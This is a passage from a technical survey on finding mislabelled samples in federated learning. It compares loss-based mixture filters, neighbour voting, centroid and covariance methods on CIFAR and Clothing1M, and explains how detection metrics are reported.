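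Networks trained on partly wrong labels tend to fit the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later, so mislabelled samples have a high loss for a time. *FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier experiments that found two phases. At first, the network learns the true pattern, and its internal representation of the data uses fewer dimensions. Later, it fits the wrong labels, and the number of dimensions grows again. By 2019, researchers had used this observation to build filters for centralised training. One of them, DivideMix, repeatedly splits the training data by loss and treats the high-loss part as unlabelled.

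Training loss can reveal wrong labels early in training, when the network has learned what images of a class have in common but can't yet tell one from another. Suppose a client has 100 images of a 0, of which 80 are labelled 0 and 20 have labels picked at random from the other nine digits. The network gives all 100 images about the same probabilities. The average loss is lowest when these match the shares of the labels, 0.8 for the label 0 and about 0.022 for each of the others. A correctly labelled image then has a loss of 0.22 and a mislabelled one a loss of 3.8.

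To reduce the loss further, the network has to memorise the 20 mislabelled images one by one, which takes many more passes over the data. All 100 losses are then close to zero, so the filter can no longer distinguish the mislabelled images from the correctly labelled ones.

### From losses to flagged samples

The procedure has five steps.

1. The client trains the model on all its samples for a few passes. This is the warm-up.
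2. It computes the loss ℓ of every sample.
3. It fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to the losses, which describes their distribution as the sum of two bell curves, one at low and one at high losses. Each curve has a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a weight π, the share of samples that belong to it.
4. For each sample, it computes the probability that the loss comes from the high-loss curve.
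5. It flags the sample if this probability exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.5.

With L for the low-loss curve, H for the high-loss curve and N for the height of a bell curve at ℓ, the probability in step 4 is

P(H | ℓ) = π_H · N(ℓ; μ_H, σ_H) / [π_L · N(ℓ; μ_L, σ_L) + π_H · N(ℓ; μ_H, σ_H)]

The client fits the two curves with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with a guess for each curve's mean, spread and weight, and uses these values to compute P(H | ℓ) for every sample. It then recalculates the values for each curve, counting each sample in proportion to its probability of belonging to that curve. It repeats these two calculations until the values stop changing.

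Suppose the fitted low-loss curve has a mean of 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a weight of 0.7, and the high-loss curve has a mean of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.6 and a weight of 0.3. Four of the client's samples then have the following results.

| Probability of the given label | Loss | Probability of belonging to the high-loss curve | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.002 | no |
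| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.30 | no |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.76 | yes |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | above 0.999 | yes |

In this example, the filter flags samples whose self-confidence is below about 0.43. This threshold follows from the distribution of the client's own losses, so the client doesn't choose it.

Step 2 takes one pass over the data without updating the model, and fitting the two curves takes almost no time. But a two-component mixture always splits the samples into two groups, even if every label on the client is correct. On such a client, the second curve covers the samples that are harder to learn, and the filter flags them.

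### The filter needs a partly trained model

A loss filter can't use the model the server sends out in round one, because that model is untrained. With ten classes, it gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so every sample has a loss of about 2.3 whether its label is right or wrong. The label check in confident federated learning can run before the client's first round because the client trains its own checking models.

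The client can warm up the model on its own uncleaned data, but if it sends that model to the server, the wrong labels have already influenced the global model. Otherwise it has to wait for the server to supply a partly trained model, then compute the losses before its next local training. Tuor and colleagues avoid the wait by having the server supply a benchmark model trained on trusted data.

A client that joins late can check its labels by their loss more reliably than one that has taken part from the start, because the global model has never trained on the late client's labels, so their losses are out-of-sample.

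### FedCorr screens the clients first

In FedCorr, Xu and colleagues try to exempt clean clients from filtering. The server first divides the clients into clean and noisy ones, and only the noisy ones filter their samples by loss.

To do this, each client measures the local intrinsic dimensionality of its model's predictions. On a flat sheet of evenly spaced points, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many neighbours. In a solid, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in eight times as many. The growth in volume V with radius r therefore reveals the number of dimensions m:

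m = log(V₂ / V₁) / log(r₂ / r₁)

A prediction over ten classes is a list of ten probabilities, which defines a point in space. FedCorr estimates m around each point from the distances r_i to its 20 nearest neighbours, where r_max is the largest of them:

m ≈ −1 / [(1/20) · Σ ln(r_i / r_max)]

The predictions of a model trained on clean data form one tight cluster per class. Random wrong labels pull samples out of their cluster in different directions, which spreads the clusters out and raises the average dimension. The client sends this average to the server.

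Every client trains once per iteration. The server adds up each client's scores over several iterations and fits a two-component mixture to the totals. It uses totals because scores from later iterations are less informative on their own. By the fourth iteration on CIFAR-10, the scores of clean and noisy clients had begun to overlap, while the totals remained well separated.

Each noisy client then runs the loss filter and takes the share of flagged samples as its estimated noise rate. FedCorr corrects the labels of flagged samples instead of dropping them. On CIFAR-10, the client takes the half of its flagged samples with the highest losses and replaces each label with the global model's prediction if the model gives that prediction a probability of at least 0.5. After five iterations, the server trains the global model for 500 rounds on the clients with an estimated noise rate of at most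 10%. The remaining clients use this model to relabel their data again, and all clients then train for another 450 rounds.

Xu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and 500 images per client. In the hardest setting, each client had an 80% chance of being noisy, and a noisy client had between 50% and 100% of its labels replaced with random ones. Test accuracy was 72.0% with plain federated averaging and 90.6% with FedCorr. DivideMix reached 94.4% when one party held all the data but only 68.0% when each client ran it alone. Noise explains only part of that gap, since even with all labels correct, DivideMix reached 95.6% on the combined data and 78.0% when each client ran it alone.

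The researchers also tested FedCorr with parts removed. In the hardest setting, accuracy was 90.6% with the full method, 88.8% without relabelling, 83.8% without the training rounds on clean clients, and 72.7% when the first stage did not limit each round to a very small fraction of clients. FedCorr's high accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that its loss filter finds wrong labels well. The filter also contributes through its noise estimates, which determine which clients count as clean in the second stage.

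Relabelling can also do harm. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, FedCorr reached 72.6% accuracy with no added noise, lower than the 74.4% it reached when 40% of clients were noisy. The researchers suggest that correction introduced new errors into clean data. They also warn that a client that joins late has had less time to build up a high total score, so the server may mistake a noisy newcomer for a clean one.

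### FedDiv pools the mixtures

In FedCorr, each noisy client still filters its labels by fitting two curves to its own losses. *FedDiv* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces these separate filters with one that all clients share.

After local training, each client fits a two-component mixture to its losses and sends the server the mean, variance and weight of each component. The server keeps the latest values from every client, including those that didn't take part in the current round, and combines them into a global mixture. In the next round, the selected clients download the global model and this mixture, which they use to split their samples at a cut-off of 0.5.

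A shared mixture helps clean clients most. Suppose a clean client's losses run from 0 to 1. If the mixture were fitted to that client alone, its high-loss curve might be centred on 0.6, and the filter would flag a correctly labelled sample with that loss. Under the two shared curves from the worked example, the same sample has only a 3% chance of belonging to the high-loss group, because the high-loss curve reflects the losses of wrong labels on other clients.

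Li and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-100 clients with 1,000 images each. The first had only correct labels, and filtering worked worst on it of all the clean clients. Its own filter classified 55.0% of the labels correctly and the shared filter 82.2%, so their false-positive rates were 45% and 18%. The second client had random labels on 72.5% of its images, and the two filters were almost equally accurate on it, at 91.8% and 93.6%.

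FedDiv discards the labels of flagged samples and assigns the global model's prediction if that model is at least 75% confident. It then keeps only the samples for which the global model and the client's own model predict the same class. A client with an estimated noise rate below 10% skips these steps and trains on its data unchanged. The clean client above would not have qualified to skip them even with the shared filter, because 18% of its samples looked mislabelled.

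The table compares the best test accuracy each method reached during training. In the first four rows, 50% to 100% of the labels on each noisy client were replaced with random ones. Clothing1M is a set of a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors.

| Dataset | Chance that a client is noisy | Plain averaging | FedCorr | FedDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same class mix on every client | 60% | 81.2% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
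| CIFAR-10, same class mix on every client | 80% | 72.0% | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 60% | 67.8% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100, same class mix on every client | 80% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 65.5% |
| Clothing1M, non-IID | real errors | 70.5% | 72.6% | 73.0% |

To isolate the effect of pooling, Li and colleagues also ran FedDiv with separate local filters. Accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 was 81.3% with local filters, 83.2% when the server pooled only the current round's mixtures, and 85.3% when it pooled all the mixtures. Results varied by two to four points between runs, so the order is plausible but the exact gains are uncertain. On Clothing1M, which has no artificially added noise, the full method gained only 2.5 points over plain averaging.

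### FedGSCA changes the cut-off

*FedGSCA* (Ye, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the shared filter to medical images, where hospitals differ in annotation quality and some diseases are rare. Its global sample selector is also a pooled mixture. The server averages the clients' means, variances and mixture weights, counting each client in proportion to its dataset size. At the start of a round, each client downloads the global model and the selector, computes its samples' losses with the model, and splits the samples with the selector before training on any of them.

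The cut-off varies from client to client. A sample counts as clean if its probability of belonging to the low-loss curve is at least

τ = min(0.5 · (1 + s / m), 0.8)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the client's losses. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to m to avoid division by zero.) With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.6. The reasoning is that a noisy client's losses are more spread out, so its samples should face a stricter test.

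The formula may adapt less than Ye and colleagues intend. The cut-off reaches its limit of 0.8 once the standard deviation reaches 60% of the mean. In the worked example, the client's losses have an overall mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.86, so the cut-off is 0.8. A clean client with only the low-loss curve, which has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, has the same cut-off. The second sample in that example has a 70% chance of being clean, so it passes FedDiv's test but fails this one.

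FedGSCA replaces a flagged sample's label with the global model's prediction if the model is confident enough. It requires less confidence for some classes than for others, so that rare diseases don't disappear from the training data. As printed, the formula for this threshold depends on both how common a class is and how confident the model is. If the model predicts one class for 900 clean samples and another for 100, with equal confidence, the rarer class's threshold is a ninth of the other's. This keeps more samples of rare diseases but also lets in very doubtful new labels. The training loss partly compensates by allowing several plausible labels for a doubtful sample.

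Ye and colleagues tested FedGSCA on a real collection of colon slides and on two medical datasets with artificial noise. They report that it outperformed earlier methods, especially when noise was extreme or differed widely between clients.

Averaging mixtures also gives a malicious client a new way to disrupt detection. Suppose there are 50 clients of equal size, and 49 of them report a mean of about 0.3 for the low-loss curve. If the last one reports 100, the pooled mean rises to 2.3, and every client then treats losses typical of wrong labels as normal. The server could prevent this by capping the reported values or using their median.

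### Memorised errors and hard samples

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FedRG* that loss is an unreliable sign of a wrong label, particularly on non-IID clients. Networks eventually memorise mislabelled samples, whose loss then falls, so the filter keeps them. It also often removes correctly labelled samples that are hard to recognise, because their loss stays high.

Checking labels by their loss is most likely to flag correct labels as wrong in rare classes. If a client has 950 photographs of cats and dogs and 50 of horses, its model will be biased towards cats and dogs, and the horse photographs will have high losses even if all their labels are right. Wen and colleagues add that a warm-up on wrong labels can distort the model before the first filtering. They prefer to compare each sample with similar ones, using features that the network learns without labels.

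The remedy for memorisation is to filter labels early in training and then keep the model from fitting the wrong ones. FedCorr and FedDiv warm up with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two samples and their labels and so weakens the influence of any single wrong label. *FedFixer* (Ji, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds one term to the training objective to reduce the effect of unconfident predictions and another to keep each client's personalised model close to the global one.

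There is some evidence that this works. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues found that FedDiv's filters were better at telling right labels from wrong ones at round 500 than at round 50, especially on clean clients. If memorisation were the main problem, the filters should have got worse. Networks do memorise wrong labels in ordinary training, but FedDiv removes suspected errors before each round, so the network has fewer of them to memorise.

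Hard samples are a more difficult problem. If the model gives the label "horse" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 whether the image shows a horse or a mislabelled cat, so no mixture fitted to a single list of losses can separate the two. Pooling reduces false flags, but 18% of the correct labels on FedDiv's worst clean client still failed the test.

FedDiv corrects for uneven classes only after its loss filter has divided the samples. It lowers the local model's scores for classes the model predicts too often, then compares the local and global models' predictions. Similarly, FedGSCA uses its class thresholds only for relabelling. A client could instead compare each sample's loss with others in the same class, much as confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class, but it would need enough samples per class to fit the curves.

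*FedClean* (Jiang and Zhang, 2025) uses the first selection more cautiously. Clients pick out probably clean samples locally, and the server trains a global model on them. The method corrects the remaining labels only after this training, using local and global predictions together. A hard sample that fails the first test therefore gets a second one from a model that has learned from other clients' data.

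How well the global model can check a client's labels depends on the other clients. Zhong, Zhang and Yuan (2026) point out in *FedCova* that most correction methods rely on clean clients and may collapse if those clients are few or hold only some of the classes. If no clean client has horses, the global model can't help with the 50 horses in the example.

### Why consistent flipping is harder to catch

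In the early-learning calculation, the wrong labels were random. If all 20 mislabelled images of a 0 are labelled 2 instead, the network gives the label 2 a probability of 0.2 for every image of a 0, and the loss of a mislabelled image is 1.6 rather than 3.8. The table extends the calculation to other noise rates, where the noise rate is the share of the client's 0s that are mislabelled.

| Noise rate among the 0s | Loss of a correct label | Loss of a wrong label, random over nine digits | Loss of a wrong label, always 2 |
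|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 3.1 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2.9 | 0.69 |

At a noise rate of 40%, the gap in loss between right and wrong labels is 2.6 with random errors but 0.4 with one-way flipping. Real losses vary from example to example, so with a gap of only 0.4, the losses for right and wrong labels will overlap heavily. With one-way flipping, the gap disappears when the noise rate reaches 50%.

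The network may also learn a consistent error sooner. If an annotator labels only slanted 0s as 2s, slant predicts the label, and the network can learn this rule without memorising individual images. The wrong labels then have a low loss even early in training.

Experiments on the damage done by wrong labels fit this explanation. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026) compared several patterns of mislabelling on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Relabelling every sample of some classes as the next class reduced the global model's accuracy more than random mislabelling did, and training failed when seven of the ten classes were relabelled this way. The experiments measured accuracy and did not test a loss filter, so they are only indirect evidence about detection.

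The artificial noise in the FedCorr and FedDiv experiments was random, which is the easier case for a loss filter. FedCorr's first step may also work less well when the errors aren't random, because it recognises noisy clients by the way random labels scatter their predictions in many directions. If a client labels all its 0s as 2s, its model can put both digits into one tight cluster. The server would then probably classify the client as clean, and the client would never run the loss filter.

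The filter wouldn't help much if the client used a model trained on its own data, because that data contains 0s labelled 2 and no correctly labelled 0s. A global model that has learned from other clients' correctly labelled 0s would give the mislabelled images a high loss. The client has to compute this loss before local training, because a few passes over its own data may be enough for the model to learn the wrong label.

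## Checking labels by comparing similar samples

A client can also check a label by comparing it with the labels of the most similar samples. If an image is labelled 2 but eight of the ten most similar images are labelled 0, the 2 is probably wrong. This can help with hard samples that a loss filter wrongly flags. A photograph of a horse in poor light may have a high loss, but the photographs most similar to it may still be of horses.

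### Measuring similarity

Pixels are usually a poor basis for comparing photographs, because shifting a picture slightly changes most of its pixel values but not its subject. The client therefore runs each sample through an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called its features. A good encoder gives similar features to samples of the same class. Some data, such as a table of measurements, needs no encoder.

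The check assumes that samples with similar features share a true label. In *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) express this as a probability of at least 1 − δ_k that a sample and its k nearest neighbours all belong to the same true class. The error δ_k is larger when the classes overlap or the encoder is poor. It also grows with k, since each additional neighbour may belong to another class.

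They also assume that a sample is as likely as its neighbours to receive any particular wrong label. The client can then treat the labels of eleven similar images almost as if eleven annotators had labelled one image.

The encoder should not be trained on the labels it helps to check. A network that has memorised an image of a 0 as a 2 may place it among the 2s, where its wrong label matches its neighbours' labels. Tran and Yong (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, examined networks that had fitted nearly all of their wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, estimates of the noise rate based on predictions or feature margins were at most 6% of the true rate. Their proposed estimates, based on each sample's gradients, were between 54% and 96% of the true rate.

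### The neighbours' vote

The basic filter works as follows.

1. The client runs the encoder on all its samples and stores their features.
2. For each sample, it finds the k other samples with the most similar features.
3. It counts the given labels of these neighbours, and the most common label wins.
4. It flags the sample if the winning label differs from the given label.
5. It drops the flagged sample or replaces its label with the winning one.

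A stricter check also requires the winning label to reach a minimum share of the votes. The table shows four invented images with k = 10.

| Image | Given label | Labels of the ten neighbours | Winning label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 0 | 2 | eight 0s, two 2s | 0 | yes, rightly |
| Another clear 0 | 0 | seven 0s, three 2s | 0 | no |
| An untidy 4 | 4 | five 9s, four 4s, one 7 | 9 | yes, wrongly |
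| A 7, on a client with only three 7s | 7 | eight 1s, two 7s | 1 | yes, wrongly |

A minimum share of 70% would save the untidy 4. It would not save the 7, because the 1s have 80% of the votes.

Zhu and colleagues derive a lower bound that helps with the choice of k. For two classes and a noise rate of at most e in each neighbourhood, the probability that the vote gives the true label is greater than

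(1 − δ_k) · P(most of the k + 1 labels are correct)

The bound also includes the sample's own label, so at k = 10 at least six of eleven labels must be correct. The second factor is then 99% at a noise rate of 20%, 92% at 30% and 75% at 40%.

More neighbours make the vote more reliable only if they still belong to the right class. At 40% noise, the second factor rises from 54% at k = 5 to 83% at k = 20. If the first factor is 80% at k = 5 but drops below about 53% at k = 20, the larger neighbourhood gives a worse bound. Zhu and colleagues calculated the bound for several encoders and chose k = 10 for all their CIFAR experiments.

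### Relabelling against a flipping attack

In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) used the neighbours' vote to undo deliberate label flips. Their simulated attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. It flips one label at a time, choosing the flip that most increases the classifier's error on separate validation data. They expected this attack to flip samples far from the boundary between the classes, where most neighbours still have the correct label.

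The defence gives a sample the most common label among its neighbours if that label's share reaches a threshold. With two classes and the main experiments' threshold of 0.5, this is a simple majority vote. The client can repeat the procedure until no label changes.

The researchers tested it on breast cancer diagnosis, spam detection and telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Each training set had only 100 samples, about as many as a small federated client might hold. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error of a linear classifier rose by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer data, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on the digits. After relabelling, the error was close to that on clean data for cancer and spam, and very slightly higher for the digits. Relabelling clean data made the classifier slightly worse.

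These are good results, but the experiments favoured the defender in two ways. Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 validation samples that the attacker could not alter. Larger values of k worked better when more labels were wrong, so a client with no trusted samples would have to guess k. The attack also made many of the flips easy to find, and the researchers left it to future work to study attacks in which the flipped samples support one another.

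### Detection without training a classifier

Zhu and colleagues' method, SimiFeat, applies the vote to larger image datasets. It repeats the vote 21 times with randomly altered versions of the images and flags any sample that loses more than half of these votes.

A second version ranks the samples instead. Each sample's score is the share of its neighbours that agree with its given label, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared shares of all labels among those neighbours. Suppose a mislabelled sample's neighbours split 60–40 against its label, while a correctly labelled sample's neighbours split 34–33–33 in its favour. Ranking by share alone would put the mislabelled sample higher, at 40% against 34%. The score correctly puts it lower, at 0.55 against 0.59. For each class, SimiFeat then estimates how many labels are wrong, using only the features and the given labels, and flags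 that many of the lowest-scoring samples.

The next table compares the simple vote with confident learning using F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and a score of 100 means perfect detection. The human errors come from paid online annotators. CLIP is an encoder trained on images paired with text.

| Dataset and errors | Noise rate in the whole dataset | Confident learning, network trained on the noisy labels | Vote, encoder trained without labels | Confident learning on CLIP features | Vote on CLIP features |
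|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human | 16% | 55.9 | 82.3 | 69.8 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 60% | 80.6 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, pairwise flipping | 30% | 76.5 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 40% | 64.6 | 73.2 | 67.6 | 76.3 |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because both methods use the same features. Under random noise, the vote's lead shrinks from almost 13 points to just over one, so most of that lead came from the encoder. On human errors in CIFAR-10, the vote still leads by 18 points.

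CORES, a filter based on training loss, scored higher than the vote on CIFAR-10 (87.4 against 81.1) when the chance of an error depended on the image. But CORES scored only 7.7 under pairwise flipping, and the kind of error in a client's labels is rarely known in advance.

With a pre-trained encoder, a client can run this filter before its first local training, without waiting for a partly trained global model or training several models of its own. The server could send every client the same public encoder. For 1,000 images, SimiFeat needs 21,000 runs of the encoder, and about 500,000 comparisons in each repetition, which is little work for most computers.

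Cleaning also improved accuracy on Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs with real labelling errors. Cleaning with an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet kept 77% of the photographs, and training on these gave a best accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 70.3% on the full set. But all these experiments held the data in one place, so a CIFAR-10 image could have neighbours among 5,000 images of its own class, while a federated client may have only fifty images of that class.

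### Centroids from other clients

Clients can't search one another's datasets for neighbours, but they can share averages. In *Robust Federated Learning with Noisy Labels*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2020) compare each sample with one centroid per class, the average of that class's features. Later papers call the method RoFL.

At the start of a round, the server sends the global model and a global centroid for each class. The client averages the features of its low-loss samples in each class to get its own centroids. It then mixes the two:

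c = (1 − s²) · c_global + s² · c_local

Here s is the cosine similarity of the two centroids, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. At s = 0.9 the client's own centroid has a weight of 81%, and at s = 0.3 only 9%. A client whose 0s are mostly mislabelled may therefore end up with a centroid close to those of the other clients.

The client trains on a sample's given label if the sample's features are most similar to the centroid of that label's class. Otherwise it trains on the global model's prediction. An extra term in the training loss pulls the samples that keep their given labels towards their class centroids. The client then sends its model and centroids to the server, which gives more weight to centroids that resemble the previous global ones. The centroids add at most 0.03% to the size of the model parameters that clients already send.

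Yang and colleagues compared RoFL with Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss samples for each other. They used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, the same class mix on each client, and noise rates of 10% to 60%. With 40% random noise, RoFL reached 88.7% test accuracy and Co-teaching reached 84.4%. With 60%, the accuracies were 83.0% and 57.7%, respectively. With 45% of labels moved to one particular wrong class, they were 88.8% and 55.2%.

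RoFL gains more from relabelling untrusted samples than from ignoring them. At 40% noise, ignoring them raised accuracy from 74.5% to 77.8%, while giving them the global model's labels raised it to 88.7%. RoFL also uses loss to choose the samples for its centroids, and the researchers set one parameter for this step to the true noise rate. A real client wouldn't know that rate, but the researchers report that the results depend little on the setting.

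The detection figures are harder to interpret. At 10% noise, Yang and colleagues report a precision of 99.7% and a detection rate of 93.3%. With 50,000 images, the clients would have wrongly flagged only about 14 of the 45,000 correct labels. At 60% noise the reported precision falls to 94.4%, although precision usually rises when there are more wrong labels to find. The figures would make more sense if they described the trusted samples, so that 99.7% of the samples trusted at 10% noise had correct labels.

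One experiment approximates a majority-poisoned client. Each client had one randomly chosen class in which every label was wrong, and random noise in the other classes. Accuracy was 91.1% with 10% noise in the other classes and 83.1% with 60%, about the same as when no class was wholly mislabelled. About nine in ten clients still had some correct labels for any given class, so the global centroids could make up for the correct labels each client lacked. They could not have done so if every client had mislabelled the same class.

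### Clusters learned without labels

RoFL checks labels using features from a network trained on those same labels. FedRG, by Wen and colleagues, first trains its encoder without labels. Each client makes two altered copies of every image, for instance by cropping it differently, and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar features and different images dissimilar features. The server averages the clients' encoders as usual. FedRG scales every feature vector to the same length, so the vectors differ only in direction.

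Each client then sorts its feature vectors into clusters, ten by default, plus a background group for samples that fit none. A von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, describes each cluster. The client next calculates how the samples with each given label are spread over the clusters. If γ_g is the probability that a sample belongs to cluster g, and β_g is the share of its labelled class in that cluster, its score is

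Σ_g β_g · γ_g

Suppose 90% of the samples labelled "horse" are in cluster A and 10% are in cluster B. If a sample with that label has a 95% probability of belonging to A and a 5% probability of belonging to B, its score is 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.86. If those probabilities are reversed, its score is 0.14. The client fits two bell curves to these scores, much as a loss filter does with losses, to separate suspected errors from the rest. The clusters and the label shares stay on the client, which sends only its network to the server.

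Wen and colleagues used ten strongly non-IID clients, each with 40% of its labels wrong. The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all clients had the same pattern of errors. Symmetric cross-entropy, which FedRG also uses, is a training loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

| Method | Random errors | Errors to one particular class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 42.6% | 43.9% |
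| FedCorr | 35.8% | 36.8% |
| FedClean | 39.9% | 41.7% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy alone | 59.2% | 48.3% |
| FedRG | 63.3% | 64.9% |

FedRG beat the loss-based FedCorr by about 28 points, but the experiment was unfavourable to FedCorr because it begins by separating clean clients from noisy ones, and every client here was equally noisy. Symmetric cross-entropy is a more informative comparison. FedRG beat it by only four points with random errors but by almost 17 when the errors went to one particular class. On CIFAR-100 with random errors, symmetric cross-entropy by itself did better, at 56.4% against FedRG's 52.0%.

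### Covariances instead of averages

Zhong and colleagues object that mislabelled samples shift a class's centroid. FedCova instead describes each class by its covariance matrix, which records how its features vary together. The method treats every class's average as zero and trains the network so that different classes vary in different directions.

In a two-dimensional example, the features of cats have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second, and those of dogs have variances of 0.2 and 3. Both classes have the same average, so the client can't tell them apart by their centroids. But a sample with the features (2, 0.3) still fits the cats much better. To measure this, the client divides each squared feature by the class's variance and adds the results. This gives 4/4 + 0.09/0.2 = 1.45 for cats and 4/0.2 + 0.09/3 = 20.03 for dogs, and the client chooses the class with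 the lower value. FedCova uses a more general version of this distance, with 128 features.

Every client sends the server its model and one covariance matrix per class, and the server averages the matrices by the number of samples. Before a client checks its labels, it can remove its own contribution:

Σ_others = (N · Σ_all − n · Σ_own) / (N − n)

Here N is the number of samples with a given label on all clients, and n is the number on this client. If the client has 100 of the 1,000 samples labelled "horse", the other 900 serve as the reference for that label. The client relabels a sample if this comparison shows, with enough confidence, that the sample matches another class better.

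Zhong and colleagues tested FedCova on 20 non-IID clients. The next table gives some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies.

| Errors | Share of clients that are noisy | Average noise rate on a noisy client | Plain averaging | FedCorr | RoFL | FedCova |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 50% | 72.4% | 84.9% | 77.8% | 86.5% |
| Random | 80% | 70% | 22.3% | 48.2% | 44.1% | 65.0% |
| Mainly to one particular class | 40% | 30% | 72.1% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 88.0% |
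| Mainly to one particular class | 60% | 70% | 43.4% | 30.7% | 41.4% | 87.3% |

FedCova's lead over FedCorr is small in the easiest case and almost 57 points in the last row, where FedCorr does worse than plain averaging. RoFL does much worse here than in its own tests, where all clients had the same class mix.

Finding wrong labels contributes little to FedCova's lead. When 60% of clients had noisy labels, with an average of 70% random errors on each, accuracy was 80.7% with relabelling and 77.9% without it. Removing the term that loosens the covariance estimates lowered accuracy much more, to 69.5%. Relabelling starts only in round 200 of 500, so wrong labels influence the global model long before any client corrects them.

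*FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) takes reference directions only from clients that appear to be clean. A noisy client changes a sample's label only if the class whose main direction aligns best with the sample's features is also the class whose residual directions align least with them. The method targets random errors.

### When similar samples mislead

The encoder limits how accurate the vote can be. Zhu and colleagues tested SimiFeat's ranking version on the human errors in CIFAR-10 with several encoders. With a network that had learned from CIFAR-10's true labels, all of a sample's neighbours shared its class 99% of the time, and the F1 score was 98.4. With a small network pre-trained on ImageNet, the figures were 36% and 75.4. With an encoder trained without labels on CIFAR-100, they were only 19% and 60.0.

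A client can't measure this agreement itself, because that requires the true labels. An encoder trained on everyday photographs might group X-rays by the machine that took them instead of by diagnosis, and the filter would still flag samples as mislabelled, with high confidence.

Rare classes are a problem even with a perfect encoder. A class with five samples can supply at most four of a sample's ten neighbours, so a common class that looks similar can outvote it. Using fewer neighbours helps, but then a few wrong labels can decide the vote. Sharing centroids or covariances works better if other clients have the class. FedSIR's test for noisy clients compares the classes within each client, so it can't assess a client that has only one class.

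Consistent flipping can make the wrong label win the vote. Suppose a client has 100 images of a 0 and labels 60 of them 2. On average, an image of a 0 then has six neighbours labelled 2 and four labelled 0, so the filter tends to keep the wrong labels and flag the correct ones. If the client also relabels the flagged images and breaks ties at random, one pass raises the share of its 0s labelled 2 from 60% to about 73%. Random errors at the same rate do much less harm because each of the nine wrong digits gets fewer than one vote on average, while the correct digit gets four and usually wins.

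An attacker can defeat this check without flipping most of a class. For example, it can flip only the slanted 0s, which may be just a tenth of the class, because their nearest neighbours are other slanted 0s with the same wrong label. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an algorithm with provable guarantees for choosing which labels to flip to damage a nearest-neighbour classifier.

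Comparing samples with centroids can sometimes work when the vote fails. If the client in the example also has 100 correctly labelled 2s, the centroid for 2 averages 100 real 2s and 60 mislabelled 0s, but the centroid for 0 averages only real 0s. A mislabelled 0 is still closer to the centroid for 0, provided the encoder separates the two digits well. But if the client also labels 60 of those 2s as 0s, each centroid contains more samples of the other digit than of its own, so samples of each digit are closer to the wrong centroid.

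## How detection is measured and what the reported figures mean

To measure how well a label filter works, researchers have to know which labels are wrong. They usually take a dataset with reliable labels, change some of them, run the filter and compare its flags with their record of the changes. Real clients have no such record, so anyone choosing a filter for them has to rely on figures from other people's tests, and papers use the same terms for quite different figures.

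### Four outcomes and four measures

A filter either flags a sample or keeps it, and the sample's label is either wrong or right. The table shows the counts for these four outcomes for a hypothetical filter on a client with 4,000 samples, 10% of them mislabelled.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 352 | 48 | 400 |
| Correctly labelled | 180 | 3,420 | 3,600 |
| Total | 532 | 3,468 | 4,000 |

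Most published detection figures are ratios from a table like this one:

- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of mislabelled samples that the filter flags. Here it is 352 of 400, or 88%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of correctly labelled samples that the filter flags, 180 of 3,600, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged samples that are in fact mislabelled, 352 of 532, or 66%.
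- Overall accuracy is the share of all samples that the filter treats correctly, 352 + 3,420 of 4,000, or 94%.

Overall accuracy is the least useful of these measures, because most labels are usually correct. A filter that flags nothing would score 90% here. Wen and colleagues report overall accuracy for FedRG under the name "clean–noise recognition accuracy". They mislabelled 40% of each client's samples, so a filter that flags nothing would score 60% in their tests.

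Precision and recall also depend on which samples a paper counts as positives. The definitions above count mislabelled samples, but in one of Wen and colleagues' comparisons, a "false negative" is a correctly labelled sample that the filter flags. If correctly labelled samples are the positives, the filter in the table has a precision of 99% (3,420 of 3,468) and a recall of 95%, instead of 66% and 88%.

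### Measures that need no cut-off

Most filters give each sample a score and flag the samples beyond a cut-off. A looser cut-off catches more wrong labels but also flags more correct ones, so each of the four ratios describes the filter at only one cut-off.

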